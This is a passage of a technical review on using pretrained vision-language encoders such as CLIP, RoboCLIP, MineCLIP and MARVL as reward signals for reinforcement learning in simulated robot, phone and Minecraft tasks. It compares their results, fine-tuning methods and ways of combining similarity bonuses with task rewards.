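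The trained agents succeeded 100% of the time in CartPole and in the textured MountainCar for most regularization strengths. No agent learned to climb the hill in the plainly drawn version, even though the reward peaked near the flag there too. The peak helps only if the agent can find it, and a car in the valley learns from the rewards at nearby positions. The car also has to back away from the flag to gain speed, which means giving up some reward. A discount factor of 0.9999 makes this worthwhile, because a reward 200 steps away keeps 98% of its value.

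Rocamonde and colleagues removed the rules that normally end CartPole and MountainCar episodes early. A standard CartPole episode ends when the pole tips too far, so any positive reward, even a constant one, would teach the agent to balance the pole to prolong the episode. A standard MountainCar episode ends when the car reaches the flag, so a positive reward would discourage the agent from reaching it. In the modified version, the car stays at the flag until the episode is over. The paper also mentions a penalty for dropping the pole and a bonus for reaching the flag. These are presumably part of the true reward used for evaluation, since training agents on them would reveal little about CLIP.

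### Goals as pictures, sketches or sentences

A user can show the robot a picture of the goal instead of describing it in a sentence. *Can Foundation Models Perform Zero-Shot Task Specification For Robot Manipulation?* compared both approaches in a simulated kitchen, where a robot arm turns burner knobs and opens a microwave and several cabinet doors. Its scoring method, ZeST, accepts images from the same kitchen, photos from the internet, hand-drawn sketches and text.

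For tasks specified with pictures, the score uses the displacement formula described earlier. It compares the change from the first frame to the current one with the change from, say, a photo of a closed microwave to a photo of an open one. For tasks specified with text, descriptions replace the photos.

For the main test, which involved no learning, the researchers recorded a robot at each task and added varying amounts of noise to its actions so that some attempts failed. They then ranked the frames by score and counted how many of the top 25 showed the finished task. The table gives these counts as percentages, with CLIP as the encoder. "Chance" is the percentage of all frames that show the finished task.

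| Goal given as | Knob 2 | Knob 3 | Left door | Right door | Sliding door | Microwave | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image from the same kitchen | 100 | 98 | 91 | 100 | 62 | 94 | 90.8 |
| Internet photo | 13.3 | 17.7 | 77 | 83.7 | 80.3 | 92 | 60.7 |
| Sketch | 23 | 24.5 | 98 | 0 | 49 | 57 | 41.9 |
| Text | 0 | 0 | 8 | 46 | 4 | 1 | 9.8 |
| Chance | 4.9 | 10.9 | 5.7 | 5.3 | 33.4 | 8.0 | 11.4 |

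Text did slightly worse than chance on average and beat chance clearly only for the right door. For the sliding door, a third of all frames showed the finished task, but only 4% of the top-ranked frames did, so the score tended to rank the wrong frames higher. When the recordings covered all the tasks at once, the averages fell to 77% for images from the same kitchen, 37% for internet photos, 17% for sketches and 0% for text.

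One likely reason is that CLIP's training never compares changes. It teaches the model to match a photo of an open microwave with the words "open microwave", but it doesn't ensure that the change from "closed" to "open" points in the same direction for text as for images. Pictures also have a practical advantage, because the researchers had 50 examples of each goal and averaging the scores for several of them reduced the noise.

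The researchers also used the scores as a reward for learning from recordings, with internet photos as the goals. Their algorithm, a decision transformer, learns which actions tend to lead to a high return. It reached 90.8% of an expert's return, compared with 80.7% for plain imitation and 81.2% for the average recording. This suggests the scores could be used to distinguish better recordings from worse ones. It is weaker evidence that they could guide a robot that explores by itself, and the experiment did not test text goals.

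CLIP was the best encoder in most of the kitchen tests, but not on real footage. The real footage was hand-held video clips of people opening things, with frames from other clips as goals. In the easiest version, 47% of CLIP's top 25 frames showed the finished action, compared with about 90% for ResNet50 and MoCo, two encoders trained only on images. The scores were also worse when the robot's arm hid the object, and the researchers often had to remove the arm from the image. They say that ZeST suits only tasks that visibly change an object, not those that merely change its position.

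### One score for a whole episode

A single frame may not show whether a robot is opening or closing a door, so *RoboCLIP* scores a video of the whole episode. Its encoder, S3D, was trained on HowTo100M, a collection of short clips of people performing everyday activities, paired with descriptions. *RoboCLIP* keeps 32 frames from each 128-step episode, and S3D turns them into one vector. The episode's only reward is the dot product of this vector with the embedding of the task. The task can be a sentence or a video, since S3D embeds both in the same space.

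RoboCLIP tested sentence prompts on three tasks from Meta-World, a set of simulated robot-arm tasks. The prompts were "robot closing green drawer", "robot pushing red button" and, for closing a door, "robot closing black box", which describes how the door looks in the simulator. Agents trained only on the reward from these prompts earned more than twice as much true task reward as agents trained with two imitation methods, GAIL and AIRL. The paper reports that RoboCLIP's agents could already complete the tasks at that point. They stayed ahead after all the agents were fine-tuned on the true task reward.

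GAIL and AIRL were weak baselines because they usually need many demonstrations and received only one. However, their reward was based on the simulator's exact state, which gave them an advantage over RoboCLIP, whose reward came only from images.

Sentences were not enough for harder tasks, such as pushing a coffee cup or opening a tap. The arm sometimes approached the object but did not finish the task. Fine-tuning on a single demonstration with recorded actions then improved performance by about 200%.

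For the simulated kitchen, which looks very different from S3D's training videos, the researchers used one video of the robot doing the task. With no other reward, agents learned to move a kettle and to open a sliding cabinet and a hinged one. They also copied the style of the demonstration. In the hinged-cabinet video, the robot twirled its wrist, and the trained robot did the same, missed the handle, and opened the door by pushing near the hinge. Apparently S3D could represent the movement even though the kitchen looked so different.

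The sentence and video tests shared only one task, closing a drawer, so their results are otherwise hard to compare. For that task, the researchers took the embedding of a video in which the robot pushes a button, subtracted the embedding of "red button" and added that of "green drawer". A reward based on the resulting embedding worked better than one based on a sentence alone, so even a video of a different task contained useful information about how the arm should move.

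RoboCLIP also used the true reward to choose which version of each agent to keep, so its results look better than a user without a true reward could expect. Rocamonde and colleagues avoided this problem in their humanoid experiments by choosing the version with the highest CLIP score. Fine-tuning the RoboCLIP agents was also sometimes unstable, probably because RoboCLIP's rewards are much smaller than the true rewards that replace them.

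The researchers also tried ordinary CLIP, which compared the last frame of each episode with a sentence. It gave no useful signal, which they suggest is because a still image contains no information about motion. But the test doesn't isolate the effect of motion, since the version that worked best used a video demonstration instead of a sentence.

### A simulated home and a phone

The best results on household tasks using text and unmodified encoders come from *Vision-Language Models as a Source of Rewards*, by researchers at Google DeepMind. They used the binary reward described earlier, which is 1 when the task prompt's probability passes a threshold.

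Their first environment, Playhouse, is a simulated home that the agent sees in first person. It has three kinds of task. In "find", the agent has to get as close as possible to a named object. In "lift", it also has to grab the object and raise it, and in "pick and place" it has to put the object near another one. The other environment is a simulated Android phone, which the agent operates by tapping, swiping and typing. The agent has to open one of ten common apps, such as Gmail or Calculator. A larger set of tasks adds fifty less familiar apps.

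The encoders were versions of CLIP, pretrained with its contrastive method and then kept fixed. The image encoder was either a convolutional network (NFNet) or a transformer (Swin), and the text encoder was BERT. The paper doesn't describe the pretraining images, so it is unclear whether they included many phone screenshots or computer-generated rooms.

The agent started with a random policy and received the goal as text. It learned from the encoder's reward alone, using the Muesli algorithm. In every group of tasks, the true reward rose along with the encoder's reward, although a gap remained between them. Within the training budget, the researchers never saw the true reward fall while the encoder's reward kept rising.

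Part of the gap may come from testing the agent on new goals rather than from the encoder's mistakes. The published curves show the encoder's reward on the training goals but the true reward on goals that the agent had not trained on. If the agent does worse on new goals, a gap would appear even with a perfect encoder.

The researchers also compared encoders with 200 million to 1.4 billion parameters. On recorded Playhouse episodes, larger encoders had better precision (the share of rewards that are deserved) and recall (the share of successes that earn a reward). Agents trained with larger encoders also earned more true reward, and this improvement was not confined to the largest model, as it was in the kneeling test.

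Precision matters most early in training, when successes are rare. Suppose that 100 out of 10,000 frames show success, and that an encoder rewards 90% of these but also 1% of the others. The agent then receives 90 correct rewards and 99 false ones. It would learn more from the encoder's mistakes than from real successes, even though the encoder judges about 99% of all frames correctly.

Prompt wording also had a large effect. For the phone tasks, the researchers tried "Open [app]", "Open the [app] app", "Screenshot of [app]" and "Screenshot of [app] on Android". The more descriptive and specific prompts worked better. Captions on the internet usually describe a picture instead of giving an instruction, so a description of the finished state is closer to CLIP's training data.

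### Robot-arm tests in 2025 and 2026

More recent tests on robot arms are less encouraging. Liu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *VLP*, used unmodified CLIP as the reward for learning from recorded attempts at five Meta-World tasks. They also measured how well CLIP's scores correlated with the true reward. For comparison, the last column gives the success rate of agents that learned from 100 pairs of clips, each labelled according to which clip had the higher true reward:

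| Task | Prompt | Correlation with true reward | Success with CLIP reward | Success with true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button | "press button" | 0.13 | 59.5% | 72.6% |
| Close a door | "close door" | −0.31 | 43.6% | 79.2% |
| Close a drawer | "close drawer" | −0.15 | 69.4% | 49.3% |
| Close a tap | "turn faucet left" | −0.30 | 59.6% | 51.1% |
| Open a window | "move window left" | 0.34 | 26.4% | 62.4% |

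The average correlation is −0.06, so the scores contain almost no useful information about the true reward, yet the agents succeeded 51.7% of the time. The window task had the highest correlation and the lowest success rate. The agents probably learned mostly from the recordings, which include expert attempts at every task. The learning algorithm, IQL, imitates recorded actions while giving more weight to those that seem to earn more reward. With good enough recordings, it can produce a working policy from a nearly meaningless reward. The study doesn't include a comparison with a random or constant reward, which would be needed to measure how much CLIP contributed.

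A more direct test measures how often a score picks the better of two clips. CLIP was right 57% of the time on average, and CLIP with full goal-baseline regularization only 38%. RoboCLIP was right 46% of the time for pressing a button, 61% for closing a door and 43% for closing a drawer. The original RoboCLIP agents had learned these same three tasks from text. The new test used shorter prompts and 50-step clips instead of whole episodes, which may have put RoboCLIP at a disadvantage. Short commands such as "close door" are also the kind of prompt that worked less well for CLIP in the phone tests.

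In *ReWiND*, Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2025) found an equally weak signal on 17 Meta-World tasks. Scores should rise during a successful demonstration, but their correlation with time was 0.01 for RoboCLIP and −0.03 for LIV, an encoder trained on kitchen videos. This test is a little unfair to RoboCLIP, which normally scores only complete episodes. But when each model also ranked videos of failures, near-successes and successes, RoboCLIP's ranking had a correlation of 0.00 with the correct order. Three of the researchers who developed RoboCLIP also worked on *ReWiND*, so a simple misuse of the method is unlikely.

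Training LIV on 100 robot demonstrations of 20 other tasks raised its correlation with time from −0.03 to 0.55 and its correlation with the correct ranking from −0.32 to 0.47. ReWiND's own reward model, which learns to predict how much of a task is complete, reached 0.83 and 0.82.

These findings may be consistent with RoboCLIP's original check of its encoder, in which the correct task description generally got the highest score. An encoder can recognise that a video involves a drawer without detecting whether the drawer is nearly closed.

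Since then, unmodified encoders have mostly been added to other rewards or used as baselines. In Reward-Zero, for example, Zhang and colleagues add a CLIP score to a hand-written reward for robot-arm tasks. New reward models for robots usually involve further training or a model that can answer questions. The baselines in *Robometer* (2026) include ReWiND and a language model that estimates progress from shuffled video frames. *Large Reward Models* (2026) and *RoboJev* (2026) use vision-language models to generate rewards and judge whether a robot has succeeded.

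### Why some goals are easier to score

A single frame can show whether a pole is upright, a car is next to a flag or an app is open. Pressing a button is harder to judge, because a gripper resting on the button looks much like one pushing it down. Even an easily visible goal can be ranked poorly, as only 1% of the frames that ZeST ranked highest for the text goal of an open microwave showed one.

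The size of the object also seems to matter. An app fills most of the phone's screen, and an object in Playhouse looks larger as the agent approaches it, but a burner knob takes up only a small part of the kitchen view. CLIP can still detect a turned knob if the goal is an image from the same kitchen, perhaps with help from the position of the arm. With internet photos as goals, it found turned knobs in fewer than 20% of the top frames, compared with 77% to 92% for the doors and the microwave. A small object is probably a bigger problem when the rest of the picture doesn't match the goal.

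The MountainCar test gives the clearest evidence that familiar-looking images help, since only the graphics changed. But familiarity doesn't explain everything. Agents learned in Playhouse even though it is computer-generated, and CLIP did worse than other encoders on real videos of people opening things.

Differences in what the encoder has to distinguish may explain more of these results. In the phone tasks, it has to tell Gmail from Calculator, and in Playhouse's "find" tasks it has to tell one object from another. In the kitchen and Meta-World tasks, it has to distinguish two states of the same object, such as an open and a closed door. CLIP's training prepares it better for the first kind of distinction than for the second. Playhouse's "pick and place" tasks fit this explanation less well, since the agent also has to put one object near another. A fairer test would use the same room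 and encoder for both kinds of goal, such as finding a cupboard and opening it.

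## Adapting the encoder to the environment

Pretrained encoders often fail to tell an open drawer from a closed one, and they do worse when the graphics look unlike their training images. Their scores can depend more on the camera angle or the style of the graphics than on progress in the task. Researchers have tried changing the images, training small extra layers on top of the encoder, and fine-tuning the encoder, which means training it further on images from the environment. All of these are less convenient than just describing the task in a sentence, because someone has to supply new graphics or training data.

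### Scores that follow the camera

*MARVL*, which proposes a reward method for robot arms, rendered five Meta-World tasks from three camera positions and plotted CLIP's image embeddings so that similar ones lay close together. The embeddings clustered by camera position instead of by task, so two different tasks seen from the same side tended to have more similar embeddings than one task seen from two sides. In another test, the camera view switched every five steps while a robot successfully carried out a task. The raw CLIP score fluctuated wildly, even though the robot was making steady progress.

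A fixed camera prevents these jumps, but the score may still be sensitive to the layout of the image. An arm swinging across the view may then affect the score more than the button it presses.

Further training helps most with camera positions similar to those in the training data. *AnyviewMeter* (Tu, Tan et al., 2026) adapts Robometer, a reward model that estimates a robot's progress on a scale from 0 to 1. On a cube-pushing task, Robometer's average error was about 0.25 before adaptation. Fine-tuning on ordinary images reduced the error to 0.07 for familiar camera directions, but only to 0.16 for directions far from those in the training data. Adding a second, fixed camera and averaging the two estimates reduced the error for these distant directions to 0.11. A model that processed both images together, along with the direction from which each camera saw each part of the scene, reduced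 it to 0.04.

### Changing the images or adding small layers

Changing the graphics, as Rocamonde and colleagues did for the humanoid, requires no training data. This works only in a simulator, but on a real robot one can convert the camera image instead. *Affordance-Based Manipulation Planning with Text Goals and Sim-to-Real Generalisation* (2026) converts real images to the style of the simulator in which its models were trained. A network derived from CLIP then rates how well the scene matches each sentence of the goal. The scene's score is the lowest of these ratings, so the robot cannot make up for a missed condition by doing well on the others.

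If changing the images isn't enough, one can keep the encoder frozen and train a small network on its output. FuRL, for example, adds alignment layers to CLIP's embeddings. *Rewarding DINO* (Krack, Jülg and colleagues, 2026) used an image encoder and a text encoder that had never been trained together, so its small network had to learn the connection between words and pictures. The network learned from pairs of robot states, each labelled by which state had the higher hand-written reward. The data came from 770 runs, or about 169,000 distinct steps, on 24 tasks.

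Krack and colleagues then used the network's output for potential-based shaping, alongside a reward for success. In tests on eight of the training tasks, agents solved several that they could not solve with the success reward alone. However, the training data required a hand-written reward for each of these tasks, so the network saves work only if it also scores new tasks correctly.

### Captions about position

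Unmodified CLIP could identify objects but not their spatial relations. Mahmoudieh and colleagues fine-tuned it on images with automatically generated captions such as "red block on top of yellow block".

They started with images of a robot arm moving at random among randomly placed objects. For each object name, such as "red block", they used Grad-CAM to make a heatmap of the parts of the image that most affected CLIP's output, and took the brightest point as the object's position. A standard object detector, Mask R-CNN, had failed to detect the blocks at all.

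Simple rules then turned the positions into captions for nine relations: left of, right of, on top of, below, between, in front of, behind, close to and inside. If x is the horizontal position and y the height in the image, object 1 is on top of object 2 when

|x₁ − x₂| < ε₁ and y₂ < y₁ < y₂ + ε₂

where ε₁ and ε₂ are small distances. The depth relations use a second camera at the side, and "close to" and "inside" use a camera that looks down at 45 degrees.

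The model was trained on these captions with a contrastive loss like CLIP's. It can learn only what the rules express, and some rules are crude. An object counts as "between" two others if its horizontal position is between theirs, even if it is far above them. "Inside" is defined like "close to" but with a smaller distance, so an object hovering in front of a box could count as inside it.

Mahmoudieh and colleagues started from CLIP's pretrained weights, but they report that training from scratch on the new captions also worked well. This suggests that CLIP mainly helped find the objects, while the knowledge of spatial relations came from the rules. The rules could probably have served directly as a reward, but the experiments did not include that comparison.

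The reward was 1 if the task prompt matched the image better than all the negative prompts, and 0 otherwise. Agents trained with PPO learned to push two pucks together, stack one block on another and place one block to the right of another. The robots moved only in a plane, which made these tasks easier. Over three training runs per task, they did as well as agents whose reward was based on exact positions. Agents trained on unmodified CLIP's score failed all three tasks.

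To test new instructions, Mahmoudieh and colleagues trained separate policies for 18 tasks with red, green and yellow blocks, and then trained a single policy to imitate them all. It received the instruction as a CLIP text embedding. The test tasks involved blue blocks, which the policy had never seen or read about. A policy earned one point for each step in which the blocks were in the right arrangement, and episodes lasted up to 100 steps:

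| Policy receives | Training colours | With a blue block |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 17.9 | 14.8 |
| Task number | 26.7 | 17.2 |
| Instruction as text | 29.9 | 22.4 |

For the blue tasks, the policy that used task numbers received the number of the training task with the most similar description. The text policy's advantage shows that CLIP's text embeddings helped with a new colour. It isn't evidence that the fine-tuned reward model works for new tasks, because the policy didn't use that model during the test.

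### A score that rises as the target gets closer

MineCLIP's score depends heavily on whether the right animal is in view and much less on how close the agent is to it. *Reinforcement Learning Friendly Vision-Language Model for Minecraft* (Jiang, Yue and colleagues, 2023) addressed this with CLIP4MC, which uses MineCLIP's architecture but different training data and a modified objective.

The text in MineCLIP's training data often doesn't match the video, so Jiang and colleagues transcribed the YouTube videos again with a better model. They picked sentences that name objects in the game and took the 16 seconds of video around each. They split each clip into three parts to avoid sudden scene changes and kept the part that best matched the sentence. They then kept half of the 1.28 million pairs, preferring those in which the named object takes up a large part of the picture.

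To measure an object's size, Jiang and colleagues modified MineCLIP to produce an embedding for each small patch of a frame. Patches that match "cow" better than any other object name, and by more than a minimum score, form a rough outline of the cow. The cow's size is the area of a box around the largest connected group of these patches.

CLIP4MC's training uses this size as a stand-in for progress. If the target is small, the program sometimes swaps the correct video for a random wrong one. With a as the share of the frame that the target covers, the probability of a swap is

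p = 0.5 × max(0, 1 − a/0.02)

A cow that covers 0.5% of the frame leads to a swap 37.5% of the time, and one that covers 2% or more never does. Because the label for a distant cow is often wrong, training minimizes the loss by giving such videos lower scores. Jiang and colleagues first tried giving these pairs less weight, but this did not work because training still increased their scores.

The change had the intended effect. Over 5,000 steps of cow hunting, the reward's correlation with the logarithm of the cow's size (adjusted to handle sizes near zero) was 0.81 for CLIP4MC and 0.62 for the original MineCLIP. The table gives success rates in percent after one million steps, with standard errors over four training runs. All agents also received a reward for success:

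| Task | Original MineCLIP | MineCLIP, cleaned data | CLIP4MC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Milk a cow | 84.1 ± 0.5 | 84.4 ± 1.1 | 84.5 ± 2.0 |
| Shear a sheep | 73.2 ± 1.8 | 71.6 ± 3.5 | 74.6 ± 2.1 |
| Combat spider | 82.7 ± 2.5 | 75.4 ± 10.1 | 85.8 ± 0.9 |
| Combat zombie | 57.4 ± 3.7 | 63.6 ± 8.7 | 70.4 ± 8.3 |
| Hunt a cow | 11.6 ± 11.1 | 17.3 ± 10.6 | 39.8 ± 2.5 |
| Hunt a sheep | 28.5 ± 16.7 | 33.0 ± 18.1 | 45.9 ± 7.2 |
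| Hunt a pig | 1.5 ± 0.6 | 14.1 ± 10.6 | 30.6 ± 8.4 |
| Hunt a chicken | 0.0 ± 0.0 | 15.3 ± 10.6 | 26.1 ± 3.5 |

CLIP4MC's clear gains are in hunting, where the animal runs away after the first hit and the agent has to chase it. Much of the gain is in consistency between runs. The original MineCLIP's 11.6% success rate for cows probably comes from a single successful run, since one run with 45% success and three with none would give about 11 ± 11. With CLIP4MC, all four runs must have done about equally well. The 11.6% is far below the 83.5% in *MineDojo*, but the training set-ups differed. For instance, Jiang and colleagues did not use self-imitation.

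Agents trained to hunt chickens with the original MineCLIP tended to stare at the sky, apparently because that earned a high reward. Training the same architecture on cleaned data led to more sensible behaviour. Jiang and colleagues also found that the best training data for rewards were not the best for matching videos with text. Selecting clips by the size of the object improved cow hunting from 12.1% to 17.3%, though results varied widely between runs. It also made the model slightly worse at finding the right caption for a video.

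The target's size is a poor measure of progress if the target doesn't exist yet, as in "dig a hole". Jiang and colleagues limited the swap probability to 0.5 so that the model would keep MineCLIP's ability to recognise such activities. Agents trained with CLIP4MC to dig a hole got lower MineCLIP scores than agents trained on MineCLIP's reward, but much higher scores than random agents.

### Learning from two frames

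Size is also of little use for judging what a robot arm has done, since the arm may be right next to a drawer without having hooked its handle. For CLIP-Motion, Dang and Edelkamp fine-tuned CLIP to recognise what the arm is doing from one image taken before an action and one taken after.

A person first breaks the task into an ordered list of motions, ending with the goal. For opening a drawer, the list is: reach the handle, hook it, pull the drawer, drawer open. CLIP compares the pair of images with each description and picks the best match. The reward is the matched item's position divided by the length of the list, so reaching earns 0.25, hooking 0.5, pulling 0.75 and an open drawer 1. A movement that doesn't belong to the task earns 0. An agent that pulls the drawer out and pushes it back therefore earns less per step than one that leaves it open.

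CLIP's image encoder accepts only one colour image. To make it accept two frames, Dang and Edelkamp duplicated the weights of its first layer and halved them all. Before fine-tuning, the modified layer responds exactly as the original would to an average of the two frames, so the network starts close to its pretrained behaviour. During fine-tuning, it can learn to use the difference between the frames.

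Fine-tuning used 100,000 labelled pairs of images for each task. Some pairs came from poor or random policies, so that the model also learned to recognise useless movements, but others came from policies that could already do the task. Relying on such policies limits the method's practical value, since anyone who has one may not need a new reward.

Dang and Edelkamp tested CLIP-Motion on six Meta-World tasks, with three training runs each. It did better than both Meta-World's own reward and a CLIP model fine-tuned on goal descriptions, in the style of Mahmoudieh and colleagues. A version that identified the motions from exact positions did best on every task, sometimes by a wide margin. Dang and Edelkamp attribute this gap to errors in the image model. The position-based version also beat Meta-World's reward, so part of CLIP-Motion's advantage comes from the ordered list of motions rather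 than the encoder.

### Separating the scene from the camera

MARVL needs far fewer images to deal with the viewpoint problem. It takes frames from random robot movements in Meta-World and renders each scene from several camera positions, for a total of 500 images. The simulator automatically records each image's scene and camera position.

Two image encoders, both starting as copies of a small CLIP model (ViT-B/32), process each image. One produces a scene code, which should describe the arm and the objects, and the other produces a view code, which should describe the camera position. A decoder is trained to rebuild an image from one scene code and one view code.

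The decoder rebuilds an image from a scene code and a view code that come from different images. For example, to rebuild a picture of scene A from the left, it receives the scene code from a picture of A taken from the right and the view code from a picture of scene B taken from the left. It can succeed only if the scene code describes the arm and the objects and the view code describes the camera position. The scene code could still contain traces of the camera that the decoder learns to ignore, so another part of the loss pulls together the scene codes of pictures of the same scene taken from different sides. Making all scene codes identical would minimize that part, but then the decoder could not rebuild the images.

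The final term of the loss, similar to CLIP's, keeps each scene code close to the encoded text of its task. After training, MARVL keeps only the scene encoder and the text encoder. The scene codes clustered by task instead of by camera position, and the reward stayed steady when the researchers switched cameras every five steps.

These tests show that the encoder can identify which task an image belongs to, but not that it can detect progress. Because the 500 images come from random movements, most of them presumably show unfinished tasks. Training still moves the embedding of an image of a closed door towards that of the instruction to open it. MARVL relies on its other components to measure progress.

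### From scene codes to a reward

A person divides each task into subtasks and gives each one a short description, such as "robot press button", and a target image. Let s₀ be the embedding of the starting image, s* that of the target image and s that of the current image. MARVL splits the change since the start into a part along the line from s₀ to s* and a remainder ε perpendicular to that line:

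s − s₀ = c(s* − s₀) + ε

Here c is 0 at the start and 1 at the target. As in goal-baseline regularization, the method then shrinks the remainder:

s′ = s₀ + c(s* − s₀) + (1 − α)ε

MARVL sets α = 0.8, which shrinks the remainder to a fifth of its length. It adjusts the text embedding in a similar way, using "robot arm" as the baseline prompt. The score is the cosine similarity between s′ and the adjusted text embedding, g.

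The projection removes noise but cannot correct an encoder that ranks the two reference images wrongly. *MARVL* derives a condition under which the score rises throughout the subtask. With the remainder fully removed and image embeddings of length one, it simplifies to

cos(s*, g) > cos(s₀, g) / cos(s₀, s*)

If the starting image has a cosine similarity of 0.27 with the text and 0.9 with the target image, the target image needs a similarity of more than 0.30 with the text. Otherwise the score peaks before the robot reaches the target.

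The next step is a gate that suppresses low scores:

reward = σ(100 × (score − θ))

Here σ is the logistic function, and θ is the 97th percentile of the scores from the first 10,000 steps, when the agent acts at random. If θ is 0.30, a score of 0.27 gives a reward of 0.05 and a score of 0.33 gives a reward of 0.95. The gate works less well if the early scores are close together, since a score only 0.01 below θ still gives a reward of 0.27.

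MARVL moves on to the next subtask when the cosine similarity between the current image and the target image exceeds 0.997. The target images therefore determine both the direction of progress and the end of each subtask, so text is no longer the only description of the goal. Target images had worked much better than text in ZeST's simulated kitchen tests. The researchers did not test MARVL with target images alone, so it is unclear how much the text contributes.

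When one generative model wrote the subtasks and another drew the target images, agents learned the button task even faster than with human-selected images, though the results varied more between runs. *RMTL* (2026) divides a robot-arm task into stages using text alone. Agents learned faster with its three short prompts than with a single prompt.

### MARVL's results

The researchers tested MARVL on eight Meta-World tasks, including pushing an object, pressing a button and opening a door, with five training runs per task. All agents received a reward for success, and most also received an image-based reward. MARVL's agents learned faster and succeeded more often than agents trained with FuRL or with LIV, the encoder trained on kitchen videos. MARVL's agents matched agents trained on Meta-World's hand-written dense reward at pressing a button and closing a window, and did better at pushing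 an object and opening a door.

MARVL used images only to compute the reward. The policy, like those it was compared with, received the simulator's data on the robot and the objects. The results therefore don't show that a robot could learn these tasks from camera images alone.

Agents did worse with the original CLIP encoder than with the fine-tuned one. Without the projection or the subtasks, they took much longer to reach the same success rate. Without the gate, they learned to open a door more slowly, and their performance at pressing a button collapsed during training.

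One test used Panda-Gym, which has a different robot, graphics and physics engine from Meta-World. Agents using the encoder fine-tuned only on Meta-World images still reached high success rates, while agents using the original CLIP encoder did much worse. The encoder had evidently learned something more general from the 500 images than the look of Meta-World. The agents did not transfer, since each new task still required training a policy.

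### What fine-tuning costs

Fine-tuning the encoder can take longer than the reinforcement learning that follows. In MARVL, fine-tuning takes about two hours on a data-centre GPU, and reinforcement learning then takes about one hour per task on a smaller GPU. *Natural Language-Driven Viewpoint Navigation for Volume Exploration via Semantic Block Representation* (2025) trains an agent to choose views of three-dimensional data. Fine-tuning CLIP took 93 minutes, and training the agent took 21. Fine-tuning is worthwhile if many tasks share the encoder. Tu and colleagues instead adapt a separate model for each task, using 420 training runs and about 3.6 hours of computing.

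Labels are often a bigger obstacle than computing time. A simulator can render the same scene from several sides or report the position of every object, but a real robot usually can't. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) avoids the need for matching camera views by using the task description to separate useful information from the rest. The method first trains a network to predict how a video continues, given the description and a compact code, so the code has to hold only what the description leaves out. It then freezes this network, removes the description, and trains a second code to replace it. The second code should contain the task-relevant information, and the reward is based on how this code changes over time. On 12 Meta-World tasks, agents trained with this reward reached 94.3% success, compared with 65.2% for ReWiND and 56.8%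 without a learned reward.

Fine-tuning can also erase some of what the encoder learned from the web, so researchers usually limit how much it changes. CLIP4MC trains only the last two layers of each CLIP encoder, and MARVL only the last four blocks of its image encoders. *When Diffusion Breaks Constraints* (2025), which adapts CLIP as a reward for image generation, gives CLIP's original contrastive loss the same weight as the new objective. MARVL also uses a contrastive loss, but its protection is limited because it preserves the link between images and text only for the task descriptions used in training. Mahmoudieh and colleagues suggest penalising differences from the original model's output but did not find this necessary for their tasks. None of the robot and Minecraft studies tested its fine-tuned encoder on ordinary photographs, so we don't know how much general knowledge the encoders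 lost.

Evidence on new tasks is mixed. MARVL's encoder worked with a new robot, but its users still had to supply a description and a target image for each subtask. Krack and colleagues trained their reward model on opening a drawer and tested it on closing one. It ranked 93% of image pairs correctly on the training tasks but only 51%, about chance, on the new one. Part of the drop is due to the test, because the true reward for closing the drawer hardly changes until the drawer is shut. In successful runs, the correlation between the predicted and true rankings fell only from 0.94 to 0.72. The model was much less accurate on the random movements that an untrained agent mostly produces.

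## Similarity as a bonus beside a task reward

Many of the Minecraft agents and all of MARVL's agents received a reward for success as well as one based on similarity. This is possible whenever a program can recognise a finished task, which is often easier than measuring progress towards it. A simulator can check whether a drawer is open, for example, even if nobody has worked out how to reward the steps that lead there. The usual way to combine the two rewards is a weighted sum:

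r = r_task + ρ · r_similarity

Here r_task is typically 1 on success and 0 otherwise, and the weight ρ (rho) sets the size of the bonus.

### When loitering pays more than finishing

Until the agent succeeds for the first time, r_task is always 0, so the agent has only the bonus to learn from. A bonus that rises as the gripper approaches the drawer handle makes a first success more likely, but a misleading bonus can keep the agent away from the handle. Reducing ρ does little to fix this, because the bonus is still the only nonzero reward.

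Once the agent has succeeded, the similarity bonus can discourage it from finishing the task again. Suppose that opening the drawer earns 1 and ends the episode, that the discount factor γ is 0.99, and that a gripper resting on the handle has a cosine similarity of 0.28 with the task prompt. If the bonus is weighted by ρ = 0.05, an agent that keeps its gripper on the handle earns 0.05 × 0.28 = 0.014 at every step. With no time limit, its discounted return is 0.014/(1 − 0.99) = 1.4, which is 40% more than it would earn by opening the drawer.

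In general, finishing pays more only if

ρ < (1 − γ)/s

where s is the similarity at the place where the agent could loiter. The limit is about 0.036 in this example, and it would be ten times lower with γ = 0.999. A time limit also helps. With 100 steps left, loitering earns only 0.89.

Most of the 0.28 is a constant offset that even a poor match receives. Subtracting 0.25 from every score reduces the value of waiting at the handle to 0.15 and raises the limit on ρ to 0.33. Another solution is to give the agent a reward of −1 for every step until it succeeds, so that waiting at the handle yields a net −0.986 per step. Exact potential-based shaping avoids the problem for any ρ.

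ρ usually has to be chosen by trial and error. In *FuRL*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) compared several values on two robot-arm tasks. Large values usually did badly because the inaccurate bonus distracted the agent from the task reward, while small ones could make learning slow or inconsistent between runs. They settled on 0.05 and subtracted 1 from the task reward at every step.

One can also reduce ρ during training. If the program stores the two rewards separately, it can apply the new weight to old steps too. Once ρ reaches zero, the task reward alone determines the best policy. But if the bonus fades before the first success, the agent has nothing to learn from, so it makes sense to start reducing ρ after a certain number of successes rather than steps.

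### How FuRL corrects the bonus

Fu and colleagues call similarity rewards fuzzy because they capture the rough meaning of a task but get details wrong. In their tests on Meta-World's simulated robot arm, an agent guided by such a reward moved its gripper close to a window but never touched the handle. Another agent, which had to open a door, moved its gripper to where it would be after opening the door, also without touching the handle. When they scored episodes from a partly trained policy that never completed its task, some frames scored as high as an expert's frames of the finished task.

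FuRL makes two changes. The first, reward alignment, leaves the encoder frozen and adds a small trainable network to each of its outputs, one for images and one for text. The reward is the cosine similarity between the outputs of these two networks. The networks learn from pairs of frames, using the loss

max(0, r(worse frame) − r(better frame) + 0.1)

If the better frame scores 0.35 and the worse one 0.30, the loss is 0.05. The loss is zero only when the better frame scores at least 0.1 higher than the worse one.

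Before the first success, a frame counts as better than another if its image embedding is closer to that of a goal image. Afterwards, frames from successful episodes count as better than frames from failed ones, and later frames of a successful episode count as better than earlier ones. These labels are rough, because even the opening frames of a successful episode count as better than those of a failed one, although the arm has hardly moved in either.

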